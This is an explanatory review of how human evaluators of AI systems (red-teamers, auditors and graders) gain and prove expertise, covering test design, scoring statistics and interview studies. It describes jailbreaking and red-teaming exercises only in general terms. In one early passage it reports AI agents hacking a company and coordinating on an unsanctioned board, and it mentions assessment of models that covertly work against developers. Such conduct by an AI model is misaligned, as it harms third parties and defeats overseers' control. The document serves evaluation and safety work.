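# How people become expert at evaluating AI systems, and how far training can take them

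## What human evaluators of AI do, and what counts as expertise

AI developers, research institutes and contest organisers rely on human evaluators to judge the behaviour or output of AI systems. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that respond to written instructions (prompts) with text and increasingly also act on a computer. There are three kinds of evaluator. A red-teamer tries to find a system's faults by making it fail. An auditor examines a system, or its developer's claims about it, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. A grader marks single outputs, usually against a written list of requirements.

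### A case of each job

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) describes a red-teaming exercise at the hacking conference DEF CON in August 2024. Over two days, 495 participants attacked OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a filter meant to stop harmful requests. Participants had to show that the model behaved contrary to its documentation. They filed 200 reports, and a panel from the developer and its partner, UL Research Institutes, judged them and paid out $7,400.

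An audit starts from a question about the system. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and coordinated the attack on an unsanctioned message board. Two staff members of METR, a group that tests models for safety risks, and one from the research organisation Redwood Research then spent six days inside OpenAI forming an independent view of what the agents had done. Their conclusions appeared that August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Three months later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, has a task closer to an ordinary audit. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*,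 Apollo will judge whether OpenAI's models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions" and, if so, whether the company's safeguards would detect it.

Grading is more repetitive. For HealthBench, a test of AI medical advice, physicians read a conversation, a model's answer and one criterion (for example, that the answer refers an emergency to urgent care), then marked whether the answer met the criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these marks by 186 physicians. Typically two physicians marked each case, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

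### Why people still do this work

Software now does much of the work of evaluating AI. OpenAI's automated red-teaming system, GPT-Red, improves through self-play, practising against AI opponents instead of people. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written answers to medical searches, used GPT-4.1 to check 3,474 answers against 41,180 criteria.

Someone still has to check that the automatic grader is accurate. The same study first tested GPT-4.1 as a grader on 3,000 HealthBench items for which physicians had already supplied 6,200 grades. It scored 0.707 on a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the physicians, and Borgohain and Mariathas note that physicians match each other about as well as the model matches them. Because this comparison treats the physicians' grades as correct, it cannot show where the physicians are wrong. Automatic graders also sometimes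 disagree with each other. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), which compared three of them on medical answers, cites the judgment that marking against a rubric "remains far from solved".

People also decide what to look for. CSET (2024), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observed after the DEF CON exercise that software can repeat a prompt many times and count the failures, but cannot decide which kinds of failure to test for. A practitioner quoted in *Organization Matters* (2025) says that in new fields, where no examples exist yet, human experts have to write the first ones. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) reports a view among researchers that automated attacks lack creativity and coverage. This is probably less true now, since automated attackers keep improving. CSET's point holds up better, because what counts as a fault depends on what people want from the system.

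In the 2026 Hugging Face investigation, three professional evaluators had far more material than they could read, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. They could not have done the job without the agents, but judged them to have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes that assessment, along with Greenblatt's complaint that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

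There is also a political reason. OpenAI ties its outside assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it agreed to independent checks of its safety controls, and checks by a company's own software would hardly be independent. People disagree about whether the present assessments are independent either. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI restricts what the assessors may see and often approves who they are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the four organisations are well chosen but have less access than OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

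Red-teamers are also still in demand. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported $300,000 in prizes for people who can find ways past the safeguards of AI agents. Gray Swan (2026) says its community has more than 23,000 red-teamers, and it uses their discoveries to build standardised tests. That figure comes from a company that sells testing, and it doesn't show how many of the 23,000 are skilled.

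### Four skills inside the work

To find a fault, an evaluator has to come up with an input that makes the system go wrong. The possible inputs are endless, so this takes invention and a good deal of persistence. To recognise a fault, the evaluator only has to see what is wrong with an output that already exists. HealthBench's physicians did only this second task, using cases and criteria they were given. Graders can miss faults or see them in sound answers, which is why psychologists separate sensitivity (the ability to tell faulty answers from sound ones) from response bias (a general readiness to say "faulty").

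Judging severity means deciding how much a fault matters. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) advise testers to score the user's request and the model's response separately, then combine the two scores. They also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. They write for Scale AI, which sells testing services, but the DEF CON panel ran into the same difficulty. Some answers could not be judged from the output alone, because they were harmful only if the user meant harm or because they contained material that is illegal in one country and acceptable in another.

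The evaluator then has to report the fault so that others can act on it. Besides the result, OpenAI asks for the claim the test was meant to check and evidence that the result is valid. A report that a model *can* do something dangerous needs different support from a report that a safeguard fails, or that one model does worse than another. At DEF CON, the panel asked whether a flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the documentation. Most reports went back to their writers at the first stage of review because the flaw was too minor, and the most common problem was that the writer had shown another example of a known kind of failure. The writers could find faults but had trouble judging their severity and reporting them.

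A person can be good at one of these skills and weak at another, partly because the skills make different demands and partly because people practise them unequally. A red-teamer sees within seconds whether an attack has worked, but may never hear whether the report was useful. Pay can widen the gap between skills. When the DEF CON panel introduced a $50 award for interesting single prompts, participants found they could mass-produce one type, the jailbreak (a prompt that disguises a harmful request to get it past the safeguards). By the end of the first day, the panel had stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks.

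A proper test of the idea would have the same people do all four tasks on the same faults. The DEF CON account is much weaker evidence, because it comes from organisers describing participants they had coached, most of whom were hackers, not professional evaluators of AI.

### Knowing the subject and knowing how to test

Domain knowledge is knowledge of the output's subject, such as medicine, security or law. Evaluation skill is knowing how to test a system and which conclusions its outputs support. A domain expert can lack evaluation skill, as the example of one DEF CON participant shows.

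McGregor and colleagues call him the security engineer. He knew how to attack software, and he began by submitting single prompts that drew harmful answers out of the model. In ordinary security work, one working attack is often enough to prove that a hole exists. A language model chooses its words partly at random, however, so the same prompt can produce a bad answer once and harmless answers afterwards. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of requests of a certain kind. Someone who makes 300 independent attempts will see at least one harmful answer with probability

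1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

A model that fails half the time would also produce that one harmful answer, and much sooner. To tell the two models apart, evaluators need to know how many attempts the answer took, which is why the rules required participants to show that their prompts were statistically likely to produce bad output.

The engineer was frustrated when the panel rejected his examples. After several conversations with its members, he built demonstrations of systematic failure and won two $500 awards, plus another $1,000 for the best body of work. He presumably knew no more about security on the second day than on the first, but he had learned what counts as a finding about a probabilistic system.

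McGregor and colleagues cite two incidents in which lawyers filed court briefs containing case law that a language model had made up. Lawyers know how to look up a case, but it is unclear whether these lawyers checked badly or never checked at all. They were also using the system, not evaluating it. Still, their legal knowledge did not protect them from being misled by fluent text, and an evaluator who fails to check can be misled in the same way.

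*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) cites research showing that most red-teamers on company staff have limited knowledge of legal, linguistic, historical or ethical questions. It recommends mixed teams, in which technical people examine the model's vulnerabilities and domain specialists assess the real-world consequences. Companies already recruit this way. OpenAI has subject experts try its models on real tasks from their own work, and *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes a Microsoft programme that brings in universities and regional experts.

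Borgohain and Mariathas found no effect of physicians grading within their own medical specialty, but their test was weak. They had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that the physician had marked, and they measured whether physicians disagreed rather than whether they were right.

### Expertise as performance

For training or hiring evaluators, expertise means reproducibly better performance on tasks that represent the job. Years of experience, credentials and reputation may accompany expertise, but they don't constitute it.

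For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test of medical AI, two groups of physicians made the same 82,500 marking decisions. One group consisted of 80 residents (doctors still in specialist training) and 10 attending physicians. The other had 45 members, all of attending rank or above. The groups agreed substantially but unevenly, and the hard cases were often plausible answers that omitted something important, such as when to treat a symptom as an emergency. The comparison shows that the groups sometimes differed, but the physicians' rank doesn't establish which group was right.

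Checking a judgment requires ground truth, meaning the correct answer. An organiser can create it by planting a known fault in the material. Otherwise evaluators usually have to use a substitute, such as the agreed view of several physicians. Reputation often rests on such a substitute too. Bugcrowd, the platform that handled the DEF CON reports, gives people access to different levels of work based on their record on the platform. That record is closer to a measure of performance than a job title is, but it also reflects which targets a person chose and how strict the judges were.

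Statistics about evaluators are easy to misread without ground truth. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the identity of the physician accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench marks. This means the physicians were about equally lenient, but not necessarily equally skilled, because two equally lenient graders can be wrong about entirely different cases. Borgohain and Mariathas also cite an old finding from research on clinical reasoning that a physician's performance on one case does not predict performance on the next. A few brilliant catches therefore prove little about an evaluator's skill, which is why the definition includes the word "reproducibly".

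Three more terms concern how people come to perform well. Feedback is information about how good one's judgment or report was. The security engineer got it in person and within hours, whereas an auditor who declares a system safe may not find out for years, or ever, if that was wrong. Feedback is also central to the theory of deliberate practice, which holds that people improve through exercises aimed at their particular weaknesses. Transfer is improvement on tasks, systems or faults that were not in the training. The engineer got better at documenting failures in one model and its filter over one weekend, but we can't tell from the event whether he would also have done better on a different model or on bad medical advice. Aptitude is a stable difference between people that exists before they train for a task and predicts how well they perform or learn it. McGregor and colleagues say that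 several participants had understood the task by the end. The rest may have had less aptitude, less interest or less of the panel's time.

When an evaluator performs poorly, whoever runs the team must decide whether the remedy is more practice, better practice, a different person or a different arrangement of the work. The last possibility is easy to overlook, because poor work looks like a fault in the worker. But the investigators at OpenAI had six days, and training could not have given them more time. HealthBench's physicians had more than twice the odds of disagreeing when a conversation was ambiguous or lacked context, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Supplying the missing context would require no change in the physicians, though it would help only modestly, since missing information explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

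## How to measure an evaluator's skill

If expertise is reproducibly better performance on representative tasks, an organiser can measure it by choosing cases that resemble the job, establishing the right answer to each, scoring the evaluator against those answers, and testing again later with new cases. Most of these methods are older than language models. Published measurements of professional AI evaluators are scarce, so most of the numbers below come from studies of other people or of AI systems.

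### Choosing the cases

Someone who will evaluate medical advice should be tested on medical advice of the kind and quality the system produces, and much of it should be sound. If every answer in the test is faulty, a person who calls everything faulty will get full marks.

Changing the task can change who looks skilled. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), people tried to tell human answers from a language model's answers in two kinds of task. People who reported frequent chatbot use did better in the study's "AI task" but had no clear advantage in its "human task". Using only one of these tasks would lead to the wrong conclusion about whether experience with chatbots helps.

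Organisers who build a test from public collections of harmful prompts may cover only a narrow range. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two well-known collections with 9,089 real user queries and found that the prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The comparison doesn't show that the prompts are unlike real attacks, because the queries came from ordinary use.

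A hundred cases can also provide much less information than a hundred independent ones, because organisers often write a handful of basic cases and then vary the wording. An evaluator who misses one version will tend to miss the others. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each basic case and ρ is the correlation between results on versions of the same case. With four basic cases, 25 versions of each, and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the hundred cases provide about as much information as 29 independent ones.

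### Establishing the right answers

The clearest source of ground truth is a planted fault, as in games where auditors search for faults planted in advance. The organiser puts a known error into some of the material and leaves the rest alone, and so knows what the evaluator ought to find. But organisers can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of. The material they left alone may also contain a real fault, and an evaluator who spots it will lose a mark for a false alarm.

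An evaluator's judgments can also be checked against known outcomes. For example, whoever assembles a set of real and AI-generated portraits knows which ones are real. Outcomes may be less informative for audits, because a serious incident can show that an auditor was wrong to clear a system, but a year without one doesn't show that the auditor was right.

Where neither is available, experts have to decide. They should judge alone before they confer, and they need a written criterion. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, say that red-teaming studies seldom state what would count as a success. They examined ten prompts that an earlier study had labelled as breaches of OpenAI's policy on political activities. They found that one clearly asked for something the policy prohibited, seven were borderline, and two were harmless. If those labels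 were used as the answer key, an evaluator who correctly passed an answer to either harmless prompt would be marked wrong.

For some harms, there may be no single right answer. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who design and evaluate red-teaming datasets. They argue that people define what counts as harmful through the prompts, categories and metrics they choose. If so, evaluators can still be tested, but only against a stated standard, which they should see before they start.

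### Agreement is not accuracy

When experts supply the answer key, organisers usually check it by counting how often the experts agree. This is easy to do, but it doesn't measure how often they are right. Suppose two judges are each right on 80% of yes-or-no cases. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 68% of the cases (both right on 64%, both wrong on 4%). If they make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on every case but are still right on only 80%. Two judges who call every case sound also agree perfectly, and if 2% of the cases are faulty, they are right 98% of the time without finding any of the faults.

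Disagreement is more informative, because two people who give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question cannot both be right. The HealthBench physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. If every criterion had a right answer, at least about 11% of their marks were wrong. The true error rate could be higher, because the disagreement figure leaves out cases in which both physicians made the same mistake.

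Judges sometimes make the same mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two automated judges, one using fixed rules and one built on GPT-4. Claude 2.1 had an unusual way of responding safely, and both judges frequently mistook it for harm. People trained on the same handbook could easily share a blind spot too.

Errors can be common even in expert-reviewed mathematics problems, which have definite answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tests models on a collection of very hard problems called FrontierMath. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced the collection in *FrontierMath*, reporting that expert mathematicians had reviewed each problem and that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors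 in about a third of the problems, and promised a thorough human review. It released the corrected version on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, this version corrected 135 problems and dropped 12, a total of 147 of the original 350 (42%).

The two error rates are not strictly comparable, because the collection grew after 2024 and reviewers may disagree about what needs correcting. But these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 5% and 42%. The second reviewers probably missed many of the same errors as the first.

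Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that AI models scored higher across the board on the corrected problems, while their ranking stayed much the same. A flawed answer key can therefore put candidates in roughly the right order and still understate how good they are.

When human evaluators are scored against an answer key that contains errors, the best of them may lose marks for noticing those errors, while weaker evaluators who make the same mistakes gain marks. If the key is wrong about one in ten of its "faulty" entries and one in ten of its "sound" entries, a perfect judge appears to catch only 90% of faults and to raise a false alarm on 10% of sound cases. Evaluators should therefore be free to contest the key, and an item should be rechecked whenever several strong evaluators independently disagree with the key.

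### Scoring verdicts

With a key in place, two numbers describe a judge's yes-or-no verdicts. The hit rate is the share of faulty cases that the judge calls faulty. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that the judge also calls faulty. Sensitivity combines them:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, 80% gives 0.84, and 20% gives −0.84.

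The formula is based on a model in which every case gives the judge some impression of how faulty it is. The impressions from sound cases form one bell curve, and those from faulty cases form a second curve of the same width, higher on the scale. The judge says "faulty" whenever the impression passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more hits and more false alarms but doesn't change the distance between the curves, which is d′.

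Judge A catches 80% of faults and raises false alarms on 20% of sound cases, which gives a d′ of 0.84 + 0.84, or about 1.68. Judge B catches 95% and raises false alarms on 60%, which gives 1.64 − 0.25, or about 1.39. B catches more faults but is worse at telling faulty cases from sound ones.

B has more hits than A because of response bias. The usual measure of this bias is the criterion, c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)], which is zero for a judge who leans neither way and negative for one who leans towards "faulty". A's criterion is 0 and B's is about −0.95.

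*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared people with AI models at sorting real photographs from generated ones. The people recognised 84.7% of the generated portraits and 85.7% of the real ones, so they had almost no bias towards either answer. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 96.2% of the generated portraits, but it also labelled 68.2% of the real photographs as generated. A test that contained only generated portraits would have ranked the model above the people, but sensitivity (d′), calculated from these overall rates, is about 2.1 for the people and 1.3 for the model.

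Even good sensitivity leads to disappointing results when faults are rare. Suppose A and B each go through 1,000 cases, of which 2% are faulty:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| d′ | 1.68 | 1.39 |
| Faults caught, out of 20 | 16 | 19 |
| False alarms, out of 980 sound cases | 196 | 588 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 7.5% | 3.1% |

Only 16 of A's 212 alarms are right, or about 7.5%. In a test with equal numbers of faulty and sound cases, 80% of A's alarms would have been right. A's skill is the same in both, but here there are so many more sound cases that the fifth A wrongly flags far outnumber the faulty ones.

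A can raise the share of alarms that are right by being stricter. With the same d′, if A raises false alarms on only 2% of sound cases, A catches about 36% of faults, and roughly a quarter of the alarms are right. To catch 80% of faults and have half of the alarms right, A would need a d′ of about 3. Whoever runs the team should decide how strict to be, based on how bad a missed fault is compared with a needless investigation. Evaluators should know the decision before a test, since otherwise the organiser may mistake a sensible threshold for a bad habit.

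A perfect hit rate makes z infinite, so analysts usually add half a hit and divide by the number of cases plus one. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), in which people judged whether their teammates were human, applied this correction to both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. With the correction, a judge who makes no mistakes gets a d′ of about 3.4 on a test with ten faulty and ten sound cases, but about 5.2 on a test with a hundred of each. Scores near the top of a short test are therefore a poor measure of how good the best people are.

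The margin of error is also wide. If A takes a test with 20 faulty and 20 sound cases, the 95% range around the score of 1.68 runs from roughly 0.8 to 2.6, and B could easily score higher. Telling apart two judges this close would take over 450 cases of each kind, so most organisers will only be able to distinguish good judges from poor ones.

The teammate study also let people answer "not sure" and excluded those answers from d′. That is reasonable for research but risky in a skills test, because people can raise their scores by answering "not sure" on hard cases. The organiser can instead require a verdict and a confidence rating for each case, then use the ratings to check calibration. About nine in ten of the verdicts a judge gives at 90% confidence should be right.

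### Scoring red-teamers

Red-teamers produce failures rather than verdicts, and they are usually scored by attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the failure sought. This rate depends on the red-teamer's skill, but also on the target system, how the organiser defined the task, who judged the results, and luck.

An evaluator's results depend partly on how hard the target system is to break. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), forty red-teamers attacked o1-preview at five settings that gave it different amounts of computation to reason before answering. They needed the most attempts at the highest setting. A red-teamer assigned to that setting would have looked less able than an equally skilled colleague at a lower one.

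Two people can also have different success rates because the organiser counted their successes differently. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which two automated attack methods had success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method got credit for a goal if the best of 392 responses counted as harmful, while the second had only one response per goal. As the DEF CON example showed, even a model that rarely fails will probably fail at least once given enough attempts. Likewise, a person who succeeds on 5% of attempts will reach 23% of goals with five attempts at each, and 87% with forty.

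Then somebody has to decide which attempts succeeded, and that person or program has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate as well. The recorded success rate will on average be

hit rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate).

If a red-teamer truly succeeds in 10% of attempts, and a judge recognises 90% of successes but also credits 10% of failures, the recorded success rate is 18%, and half of the recorded successes were actually failures. Using the same judge for everyone doesn't fix this if the judge errs more on some kinds of output than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which two systems both fail in half of all attacks and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the recorded failure rates are 60% and 46%.

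The part played by luck is easy to underestimate. Suppose a red-teamer makes eight attempts and none succeeds. The person may be hopeless, or may have a respectable success rate and have been unlucky. The highest true rate that is still compatible with the result, at a one-sided 95% bound, is the rate p at which eight failures in a row would happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)⁸ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31.

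A person who fails all eight attempts could still have a true success rate as high as about 31%. They would have to fail 29 times in a row to bring that upper bound below 10%, and 59 times to bring it below 5%. Two successes in eight attempts are hardly more informative, since the true rate could then be anywhere from about 3% to 65%.

If a hundred red-teamers all had the same true success rate of 20% and made eight attempts each, about 17 would have no success at all and about six would succeed at least half the time. A ranking would show large differences between equally skilled people, so the variation due to luck has to be subtracted to estimate how much red-teamers really differ in skill.

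This arithmetic assumes independent attempts, but skilled red-teamers learn from each response and adjust the next attempt. Under Kaur's rule, such a campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains. If the eight failures were steps in a single campaign, the person has failed once and the upper bound is 95%, so the test established almost nothing. Eight trials would require eight attempts that carried nothing over from one another.

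A red team's failure to find a fault is also ambiguous if nobody knows whether the model had it. Kaur recommends a positive control, a reference model known to have the weakness in question. If red-teamers regularly find the weakness there, their failure to find it elsewhere is some evidence that it is absent. Kaur also asks how often the same procedure "succeeds" against an acceptable model. Suppose two procedures both succeed against 90% of unsafe models, but one also succeeds against 10% of acceptable models and the other against 85%. A single failed campaign by the first is stronger evidence that a model is safe than five failed campaigns by the second. The attack success rate on unsafe models doesn't show this difference, because it is a hit rate and leaves out false alarms. Someone who can break any model may still be very useful for finding faults to repair.

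### Putting scores on one scale

The simplest way to compare evaluators fairly is to give them all the same targets. Each person gets the same frozen version of each system, with the same goals, instructions, and time limit. One judge scores all the work without knowing whose it is, and nobody shares discoveries until everyone has finished. Any difference between two people's results then can't come from the targets, though it can still come from luck or from one of them happening to know the subject.

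Often this is impossible because people joined at different times or worked on different systems. Item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, then helps by estimating the difficulty of each item together with the skill of each person. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) uses a common form of it for people and models answering questions:

P(success) = σ(γ(β − θ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

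Here β is the person's skill, θ is the item's difficulty, and γ measures how sharply the item separates skilled people from unskilled ones. A person whose skill equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time.

A plain average of success rates favours red-teamers who are given easier targets. With γ set to 1, a red-teamer with a skill of 1 succeeds in 12% of attempts on a target of difficulty 3, while one with a skill of 0 succeeds in 50% of attempts on a target of difficulty 0. If both worked on a target of difficulty 1, the stronger would succeed in 50% of attempts and the weaker in 27%. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) creates the same problem in simulated cybersecurity data, where a weak defence faces the three easiest types of attack and a strong one faces the four hardest.

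The method works only if the evaluators' targets overlap. If one group attacks only old models and another attacks only new ones, and the second group succeeds less often, there is no way to calculate whether that group is less skilled or its targets are harder. A few targets that everybody attempts make the two groups comparable, and the estimates become more certain as the number of shared targets grows.

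When graders give marks on a scale, such as for the severity of a fault, the related many-facet Rasch model also estimates how strict each grader is. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits it to ratings of summaries by people and AI models. The log-odds that a grader gives a summary the next higher mark equal the summary's quality minus three things: the grader's strictness, the strictness attached to the aspect being graded, and the difficulty of that step on the scale. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies the approach to hate speech, recommends treating a poor fit as information about the graders or the items rather than changing the Rasch model.

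The adjustment has limits. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that common versions of the model assume a rater is equally strict with everyone and from the first case to the last, though strictness may change as raters tire. A more serious problem is that the model infers the quality of the work from the ratings themselves. If all the raters make the same mistake, it becomes part of the estimate of quality, and detecting it requires including some cases with a known answer.

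Instructions also need to be held constant. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 earlier works, 38 on manual red-teaming and 190 on automated methods. The instructions ranged from one line to more than five hundred words. Some set out detailed categories of harm, while others never explained what counted as harmful.

To see whether this mattered, they took five real sets of instructions written for people and had a language model adapt each one to three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets. An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks from each set, and the team ran them all against five models. Of the 22,500 simulated attacks, 20,812 produced usable results.

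Attacks succeeded 18.0% of the time with short instructions, 14.9% with medium ones and 19.2% with long ones, but after adjustment for the other factors, short instructions did better than long ones. The success rate was 21.7% for instructions with worked examples and 14.4% for those without. It was lower for instructions that included definitions of harm (15.1%) than for those that didn't (18.7%). Instructions that named the harm only in broad terms did slightly better overall than those that spelled it out, although the most specific instructions did best for psychological harm.

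The findings on length, examples and definitions are observational. Feffer and colleagues assigned the kind of harm and the level of detail, but took the other features as they found them in five original texts, so the apparent effect of examples may come from something else in the texts that had them. A single AI judge decided what counted as success, and the attackers were AI models. The study had no human participants, so it did not test whether people would skim the definitions or get bored by the long version. Still, its results are a reason for caution when comparing human scores from exercises with different instructions.

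### Testing again

One good result might be luck, so the evaluator has to be tested again. The second test needs new cases because people remember old ones, but the new cases may be easier, which would make everybody seem to have improved. The usual solution is to make two sets of cases, A and B, and have half the people take A first and the other half take B first. Any difference in difficulty then cancels out in the average.

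*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) tested whether intelligence analysts could tell real images from AI-generated ones before and after a training session. The session showed them 50 generated images and only 7 real ones, so it might just have made them more likely to answer "generated", and accuracy alone could not have ruled this out. Their d′, which measures the ability to tell the two kinds of image apart, rose by 0.36. Their criterion, which measures the tendency to favor one answer, moved by only 0.12, a shift that could easily be chance. The analysts had therefore become better at telling the images apart.

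A retest is especially necessary for the people at the top and bottom of the table. Among the hundred equally skilled red-teamers, the six apparent stars would average 20% on a retest, and so would the 17 who scored zero. An organiser who hired the six would be disappointed, and one who sent the 17 on a course would see them improve even if the course were useless. To tell whether the course helped, the organiser could compare the 17 with people who scored equally badly but got no training.

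## How red-teamers learn their work

Researchers have interviewed red-teamers to find out how they developed their skills. Test scores can show that one red-teamer is better than another, but not how the better one learned.

### Who takes up the work

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who deliberately made language models misbehave. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. Formal red teams for language models barely existed then, so the researchers started with the people who posted most about the activity online and asked each of them to suggest others. The 28 included software engineers, professors, an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm, and their education ranged from high school to doctorates. Most attacked models in their own time, out of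 curiosity or for fun.

The researchers used grounded theory, which meant labeling passages of the interviews, grouping the labels, and building an explanation from the groups instead of testing one they already had. They also asked participants to share their screens and attack a model during the interview, because people often can't describe everything they know how to do.

*Organization Matters* has a younger and more professional sample. Its 17 interviewees all worked in China, for technology companies, outside contractors, universities or government projects. More than half had under a year's experience of red-teaming, and nobody had more than four years. For a separate study, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues searched public collections for red-teaming datasets, invited 76 of the datasets' creators and interviewed the 22 who accepted. All had a background in computer science, 15 were PhD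 students, and only three worked in industry. Six had about two years' experience, and many had only a few months.

We therefore learn more from these studies about how people start red-teaming than about how they become excellent at it. Inie and colleagues describe their participants as expert users but chose them for their prominence online, which is closer to reputation than to measured performance.

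Several of the dataset builders came to the work by watching other people do it. One had seen Reddit users post their conversations with ChatGPT, and another had read a forum where anonymous users discussed how to "tame" a social chatbot. A third entered a red-teaming competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and expanded his entry into research projects. In the Chinese companies, managers more often assigned people the work. Some were engineers who did red-teaming on the side, and one red team consisted of four part-time interns.

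### Learning by trying, and from other people

Inie and colleagues' participants learned mostly by trial and error. One, who compared the activity to hacking at something with a machete, said he would wonder whether a model would do something and become absorbed in trying variations for an hour or two. The researchers call this an "alchemist mindset" because people mixed things together without knowing why some mixtures worked. Trial and error can produce successful attacks quickly, but a red-teamer who doesn't know why an attack worked will have trouble predicting whether it will work on the next model.

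Participants also borrowed heavily from each other. One estimated that at most a dozen people were really active on Twitter. They met in group chats and reworked each other's ideas, which reminded him of improvised theatre. Others collected examples in blog posts and added their own analysis. A member of one company's red team said the team had begun with an academic framework, but when it had to test systems that produced text, it started over and did what Twitter users were doing.

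Much of this shared knowledge consisted of screenshots scattered around the internet. People presumably post the attempts that worked, so newcomers who learn from screenshots see few failures. Most participants also had no organised way to track their prompts or the model's answers, and many said they ought to have one. Without a record of failed attempts, people cannot work out their success rates or notice what they have never tried.

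Inside organisations, red-teamers also learn from colleagues. One interviewee in *Organization Matters* found a faster way to produce test material, and his whole team adopted it. But colleagues can also narrow what red-teamers look for. Another interviewee said that red-teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for the faults that this training suggests, which the developers have already prepared defences against. A manager told a third interviewee to use his imagination and avoid any strategy already documented online because the engineers would have fixed it, though that is only a guess unless someone tests the fix.

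People also bring habits from their earlier training. Of the 22 dataset builders, 20 saw red-teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts. The other two, who had worked on language processing, saw it as a classification task, like detecting hate speech. Nineteen studied only single requests and answers, although participants said some failures appear only in longer conversations.

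Interviews are a good way to learn what red-teamers do, where they get their ideas and which obstacles they meet. They can also show how people believe they learned, but not whether they improved as a result. Someone who spent six months in a group chat may have improved because of the chat or simply through practice, or may not have improved at all. The samples also leave out people who tried red-teaming and gave up. Self-assessment is still somewhat informative, since Inie and colleagues cite a study of 92 people in which those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to succeed more often.

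### What an experienced team gives to specialists

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) sets out eight lessons from this work. The paper has the same weakness as the interviews, since the team is describing its own learning, and Microsoft has an interest in looking competent. But the team's members have seen far more products than a typical interviewee.

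Their first piece of advice is to start from the harm a system could do and work backwards to how someone might cause it. That harm depends on what the system can do and where people use it. The same model could help a novelist or summarise patient records, and a mistake in the records would usually be much more serious. Inie and colleagues found almost the reverse approach, a process of trial and error in which people often started with a trick and waited to see what came out.

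The team also found that simple methods often work as well as mathematically complex ones, and that many weaknesses lie in the software around a model. Its members sometimes play an ordinary user who means no harm. They think harmful content is probably worse when such a user receives it than when an attacker draws it out.

Microsoft's red-teamers use software to generate prompts and score answers. A language model can usually detect hate speech or explicit sexual material in an answer, but the red-teamers do not trust it to assess answers about medicine, cybersecurity or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In several operations they couldn't assess the risk themselves either, so they asked subject experts.

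The team is working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine to write guidelines for testing conversations with distressed users. The guidelines describe the situation to test, give examples of acceptable and risky answers, and list the possible harms to the user by severity. A new red-teamer could learn a good deal from the examples, because they show how an expert distinguishes acceptable answers from risky ones. The team also wants people from different cultures to help design tests, since what counts as harmful varies with politics and culture.

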